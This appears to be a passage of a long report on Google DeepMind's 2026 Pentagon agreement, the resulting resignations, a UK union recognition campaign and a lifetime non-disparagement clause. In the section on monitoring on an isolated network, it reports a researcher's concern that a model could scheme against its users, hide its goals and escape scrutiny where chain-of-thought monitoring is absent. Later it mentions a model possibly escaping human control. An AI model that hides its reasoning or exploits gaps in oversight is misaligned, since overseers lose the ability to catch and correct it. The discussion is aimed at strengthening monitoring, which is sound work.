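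Under the 2026 terms, the request need not reach Google. The main question is whether the use is lawful, and Bullock notes that autonomous targeting can be lawful in some circumstances. If the use is lawful, the "should not" clause discourages it but does not forbid it, and Google cannot veto it. If Gemini's safety filters blocked the task, the government could ask Google to change them. Google still has its 2025 principles, but it could apply them only when deciding whether to sign.

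The Pentagon might never make such a request. It has said it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons or to use AI for mass surveillance of US citizens, according to PYMNTS. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan thought models like Gemini were still too large and slow to run on a drone. He worried mainly that the contract would set a precedent for more capable models, and that tighter terms might be hard to obtain by the time those models arrived.

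### Monitoring a model on an isolated network

Turner also objects to the agreement on safety grounds, which would apply even if the Pentagon never misused Gemini. Many current models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they act. Monitoring this reasoning would be one of the best ways to catch a model that was pursuing its own goals and hiding them from its users. Turner thinks that any credible case for the safety of DeepMind's models would depend heavily on such monitoring.

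Classified networks are cut off from Google's commercial cloud, so Google's staff presumably can't monitor what a model writes there. Turner doesn't want them to read military secrets, but he worries that the military won't, by default, have its own trained people to monitor the model. A deceptive model would then face less scrutiny in a place where it could reach powerful decision-makers and important infrastructure.

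Google told Reuters that it provides access to its commercial models through an API, a standard software connection, "including on Google infrastructure". Turner guesses that for classified work this means Google servers inside the military's own network, which would send nothing back. He may be wrong about the arrangement, and his argument also assumes that models might scheme against their users. But this should be the easiest of his objections for the Pentagon to accept, because the Pentagon could train its own monitors without giving up any use of Gemini. Turner hopes it will do so with help from the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI.

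### The case for signing

Hassabis told TIME that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take for granted that democratic values would win out. If authoritarian states use AI in their armed forces, democracies that go without it may lose the ability to defend themselves. He wants Google's custom work to focus on areas such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thinks the company has a moral duty to help. He also argued that capable models are now so widely available that much of the technology is a commodity.

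Turner replies that even someone who accepts all of this doesn't have to give the Pentagon everything it asks for. Google could supply Gemini for defensive uses and refuse others, or at least lobby Congress for legal limits. The commodity argument also somewhat weakens Hassabis's case, because if the Pentagon can easily get a similar model elsewhere, it loses little when Google insists on conditions.

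Refusing might still have seriously harmed Google, as Anthropic's treatment showed. It probably would not have kept AI out of classified networks, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all agreed to similar terms. Turner thinks a second large company's refusal could have encouraged others to resist. Nobody can test that now, but it was more plausible in February, before most of these companies had signed, than in late April.

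Hassabis has also defended having a seat at the table, where he can help decide safety questions as they arise. Turner asks what the seat has produced, given that the agreement contains no binding concession to the staff who objected. According to Turner, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, independently reached the same conclusion in an essay called "Trust is not Governance". Kirsch had been one of the agreement's bluntest critics, calling its limits "meaningless weasel words" and saying he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work at DeepMind, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* also reported. Turner would rather rely on binding contracts, independent auditors and, eventually, legislation.

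The missing concessions are good evidence that Hassabis either didn't press for binding limits or couldn't get them, but they don't prove that his influence is worthless. Google can evidently still turn down military work, even without the weapons exclusion. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware summarised.

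Turner welcomed the withdrawal but noted that a review can only stop uses that Google knows about. The drone competition had an obvious military purpose that reviewers could examine. Under "any lawful use", the Pentagon can put Gemini to new purposes without asking Google, so reviewers have nothing to review. I expect Google's ethics process to keep working for made-to-order weapons but to have little effect on Gemini, which DeepMind's staff spend much of their time improving.

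### The people who left

Turner left DeepMind on 9 June 2026 without another job. He resigned because Google had given up its power to restrict how the Pentagon used its models, and because he thought this broke the promises that DeepMind's leaders had made. He did not object to military work as such, and says he would probably have stayed a few months longer if Google hadn't signed the agreement. When he resigned, he knew of only one other person who had done so over the agreement, René Mayrhofer, a director of platform security for Android who did not work at DeepMind.

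Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned in October for broader reasons. She had joined in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity through power grids more efficiently. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that she came to describe that work as "building the nice face of the devil" because her team talked about the good AI could do and never mentioned Project Nimbus. That contract barred Google from denying its services to particular Israeli government bodies, so Google had accepted limits on its control over a customer five years before the Pentagon agreement.

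Liguori stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon agreement broke, using sick leave and holiday. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her resignation letter, in which she wrote that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would "definitely be a net evil". Turner's proposal might have kept Turner at DeepMind, but would hardly have satisfied Liguori, who opposed all military work and had lost faith in the kind of AI the company was building.

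The BBC found in October that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). It is unclear for how many of them the Pentagon agreement was the main reason.

Dean's departure in August attracted more attention than any of these. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog The Midas Project, told Field that the agreement may have contributed to it. Turner, who had argued that the autonomous weapons pledge required Dean to resign, welcomed the news but acknowledged that no public information tied the departure to the Pentagon. Dean left more than three months after Google signed the agreement. He and three other leading Google researchers left together to found Discovery Loop, a startup that aims to automate experiments in science and engineering.

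## The union campaign and the dispute over the right to criticise Google, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, two months after Google dropped its weapons exclusion, the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff had sought to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU). They objected to the exclusion's removal and to Google's dealings with the Israeli military. Management had been free to ignore the letters of 2024, but British law can require an employer to negotiate with a union on certain subjects once the union has won recognition, which is the right to bargain for a defined group of staff.

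The figure of 300 is the number of people who wanted to join, and the number who did may differ. For *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) spoke to two anonymous supporters of the union. Much of the impetus came from the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza, but one of the two had joined because of what AI does for authoritarian governments in general, and counted the US government among them. The article is openly sympathetic to the organisers, and its publisher, The Worker Agency, is an advocacy firm that works on labour campaigns.

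### The recognition claim of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, eight days after Google signed the Pentagon agreement, the CWU and another large union, Unite, published a letter asking Google to recognise them jointly for DeepMind's UK staff. They addressed it to Debbie Weinstein, who runs Google's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns*. The CWU said the workers wanted "an end to use of Google AI by Israel and the US military", as quoted in Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, listed three further demands. The staff wanted Google to:

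- restore its commitment not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- set up an independent ethics oversight body;
- give each employee the right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds.

The first two demands resemble what DeepMind staff had appealed to or asked for in 2024. The right to refuse was different because Google could grant it and keep every military customer, which makes it the easiest of the three for Google to accept, at least on paper. The right would be simple to apply to work on a made-to-order weapon but much harder to apply to work on Gemini. An engineer who makes Gemini better at writing code presumably makes it better for the Pentagon as well, so an objector might have to refuse most of the lab's main work.

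The CWU also announced that 98% had voted for the bid, and Nolan's headline said that workers had voted to unionise. Only CWU members at DeepMind had taken part. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that there had been "no vote to unionize", which was also true, because nobody had balloted the staff as a whole. Union members tend to want their employer to recognise their union, so without the number who voted, the 98% is almost no evidence of what their colleagues thought. Even if all 300 people from the 2025 report had joined and voted, 98% would be 294 people, less than a third of the roughly 1,000 staff whom the unions wanted to represent.

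### Google's refusal and the talks

The letter gave Google ten working days to recognise the unions or agree to mediated negotiations. On 20 May the company said it had declined to recognise them voluntarily "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", but would hold talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The body was presumably Acas, the state conciliation service, which helps with such negotiations under the law on union recognition.

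None of the staff's campaign demands concerned pay, hours or holiday. Google described the request in the terms of the statute, wording that anticipated the legal argument it would make later in the year.

The two sides describe the failed talks differently. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had "refused to come to the table". He said it had sent human resources and labour relations staff, who treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a Google DeepMind spokesperson, said the company had acted in good faith from the start and had listened to both supporters and opponents of a union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises WIRED's report, quotes both men.

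Both accounts can be accurate. Companies usually send human resources staff to meetings about pay and holidays, and those staff may well have been courteous and punctual. But they could not cancel a contract with the Pentagon or rewrite the AI Principles, as the organisers wanted.

### The reorganisation of August 2026

In August, while the unions' claim was unresolved, Kavukcuoglu replaced Hassabis as head of the lab. Some staff had relied on Hassabis's personal commitment to the promises of 2014, which Kavukcuoglu had not negotiated.

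Google also moved its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs department. The move raised fears that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The worry about access is understandable, because a team in another department may learn of problems later than one that sits beside the engineers building a model.

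Moving the team from the lab to global affairs could in principle make it freer to object, since a team inside the lab depends on the managers whose models it examines. But global affairs is hardly neutral about government contracts, as its president, Kent Walker, had helped to remove the weapons exclusion. In May the staff had asked for an ethics body independent of management, which a transfer between Google departments doesn't provide.

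### The application to the Central Arbitration Committee

On 12 November the CWU and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that decides disputed claims for union recognition in Britain. In the application, which WIRED saw, the unions asked the committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. The organisers emailed all of DeepMind's UK staff the same day to urge them to vote, and said the organisers wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". If they win, they intend to demand that Google withdraw from its agreements with the US and Israeli militaries. They also hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will copy their method.

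The law sets out the route to recognition in stages:

1. The unions ask the employer for recognition in writing. If the employer refuses or talks fail, the unions can apply to the CAC.
2. The CAC decides whether to accept the application. At least 10% of the workers in the proposed bargaining unit, the group for whom the unions would negotiate, must be union members. Ministers have the power to lower this figure to as little as 2%.
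3. The two sides try to agree on the bargaining unit. If they can't, the CAC decides, giving most weight to whether the unit is compatible with effective management.
4. If most workers in the unit are already members, the CAC can grant recognition without a vote. Otherwise it arranges a secret ballot.
5. The unions win the ballot if more people vote for recognition than against it.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made it considerably easier for unions to win recognition. Previously, they also had to show when they applied that most of the unit would probably favour recognition, and they could win a ballot only if at least 40% of the whole unit voted yes. In a unit of 1,200 people, a vote of 310 to 290 would win under the new rule, but the old one required at least 480 votes in favour.

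The organisers told Steinhorn that they hoped more than half of the unit would vote and that most of those voting would be in favour. They don't legally need such a turnout, but it would make it harder for Google to argue that the union spoke for a minority.

Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that the staff would be voting "soon", but gave no date and did not mention an order from the CAC. In November the organisers had expected a ballot in the coming months. A vote in early 2027 therefore seems more likely than one in December. The timing depends largely on how quickly the two sides agree who belongs to the bargaining unit.

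Published descriptions of the unit differ. Nolan wrote of around 1,000 staff tied to the London office, WIRED of roughly 1,000 in "product-focused" roles, and Steinhorn of 1,200 London employees. The difference in numbers may only reflect rounding or recruitment. The phrase "product-focused" matters more, because it suggests that the unit leaves out some researchers. That boundary would be hard to draw, since the lab's research overlaps so much with improving Gemini. Anyone at DeepMind can already join a union, and recognition would determine whom the unions bargain for. WIRED, however, described these staff as qualifying for membership if the claim succeeds.

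Deciding who belongs in a bargaining unit can take weeks by itself, as another recent case involving the CWU's technology branch shows. The branch and the company that formally employs the Wikimedia Foundation's UK staff could not agree on the unit, apparently because they disagreed about managers. The CAC set a hearing on that issue alone for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026).

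*Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported that in early November Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, which is not part of the DeepMind claim, recruit at its UK offices, including the one at King's Cross in London. The agreement followed a new law that gave unions a right to enter workplaces. It allows Prospect to meet staff and sign them up, but does not oblige Google to negotiate with it.

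### What Google would have to negotiate

Winning the ballot would not give the staff a say over military contracts. When a union wins recognition through the CAC, the employer has to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. The two sides can agree to add other subjects, but Google is free to refuse. If the two sides can't agree on how to negotiate, the CAC can impose a procedure that the courts will enforce. The employer must then attend meetings and respond to proposals, but it can reject all of them.

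Steinhorn reports that DeepMind now relies on this limit, arguing that staff can negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. This is a good argument about what Google must discuss, but nothing in the law stops the unions from raising the weapons exclusion. The staff's ethical demands therefore depend on Google's consent, whatever the result of the ballot.

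They could try to obtain that consent by striking. A strike doesn't require recognition, and the CWU said in May that its wider campaign included "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as the Gemini assistant. But British law protects a union from being sued over a strike only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as terms of employment or working conditions. A strike to make Google cancel the Pentagon agreement would probably not be protected.

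A strike for the right to refuse projects has a better chance of being lawful. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), the Court of Appeal stopped a union that was protesting against apartheid from blocking a broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa. Lord Denning suggested, however, that the union might have had a lawful dispute if it had asked for a contract clause excusing its members from such broadcasts. Another senior judge, Lord Cross, later warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment just by asking for a clause. DeepMind's organisers could reply that their clause is about employment because it would govern what they do at work, but a court might not agree.

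How much pressure the staff could exert is also uncertain. Liguori, who belonged to the union campaign before she resigned in October, told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their models need constant maintenance, though she added that DeepMind's staff were not close to one. Steinhorn also reports that DeepMind worries about losing people and has had no layoffs in years. Current and former Google employees, however, had told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened them since 2018. Both accounts may be right, because an AI researcher in London is harder to replace than most of Google's workforce. That advantage may not last, and some organisers want a union now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

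One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff had never had very direct leverage and had always relied on "pointing out the problem" and making a controversial project more trouble than it was worth. The researcher hoped that a union could win a place in Google's ethics reviews or even on Alphabet's board. Recognition law provides neither, so the union would also need a voluntary deal to get them.

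### The lifetime ban on criticism

The campaign needs staff who can speak publicly about problems, but some DeepMind contracts forbid it. Two researchers resigned in October over military work, prompting UK colleagues to check their own contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). They found a lifelong non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company.

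Liguori, one of the two, had already found it hard to criticise Google internally. After she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, a senior manager refused her request to discuss Project Nimbus in a team meeting. She then shared news articles about it in internal channels. She told Breese that those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaching a policy against "aggressive language". Employers can reasonably limit political argument at work, but an employee who can't raise a concern there has a stronger reason to raise it in public. Liguori eventually did so, and also published her contract. She told Breese that she had been prepared for Google to fire her, but that the risk of a lawsuit was "different".

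On 3 November 2026 the Washington Post reported on the clause after reviewing an employment contract and interviewing two current employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. International Business Times reported in *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) that staff wanted Google to delete the clause from existing contracts. Dozens had joined an internal discussion of it, and some invoked George Orwell's *1984*, according to Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026). These employees are a small part of DeepMind's workforce, and it is unclear how many contracts contain the clause.

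Google said it does not enforce the clause against former employees and has changed the terms for new hires, but at that point it had not altered the older contracts. An executive gave UK staff the same assurance about former employees that week. A spokesperson told the Post, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

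The staff had good reason to want more than an assurance. English courts can hold a company to a promise not to enforce a contract if someone has relied on it, but the company can often withdraw the promise after giving notice. A former employee deciding whether to talk to a journalist would have to guess whether Google's next management would keep its promise. The assurance also covered only former employees. One employee argued that if Google could not enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

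British whistleblowing law already makes part of the clause unenforceable. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, no contract can stop a worker or former worker from making a "protected disclosure". The person must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a likely danger to someone's health or safety. The law sets stricter conditions for disclosures to the press than for those to an employer or the appropriate regulator. Among other things, the worker must normally have raised the matter with the employer or a regulator first, or have grounds to fear retaliation or a cover-up.

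If a DeepMind researcher had test results showing that a model about to go on sale would readily help people make a biological weapon, she could probably report them to a suitable regulator, whatever her contract said. Whistleblowing law might not protect her if she reported a 5% chance that a future model would escape human control, even though a 5% chance of catastrophe would matter enormously. An appeal tribunal has read "likely", elsewhere in the law's list of reportable concerns, as meaning more probable than not. The law would not protect her at all for simply saying that Google was wrong to sell Gemini to the Pentagon, because that is an opinion about a lawful contract.

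The 2024 *Right to Warn* letter had criticised much the same gap. Liguori told Steinhorn that, from her own research, no other leading AI lab now has such a restrictive clause. She says that "criticism is not disparagement", a distinction Google's contract does not make.

By 1 December Google was considering amending the older contracts retroactively, according to Steinhorn, who credits Liguori's public campaign. The change would be voluntary, as even a recognised union could not have made Google negotiate over a clause unrelated to pay, hours or holidays.
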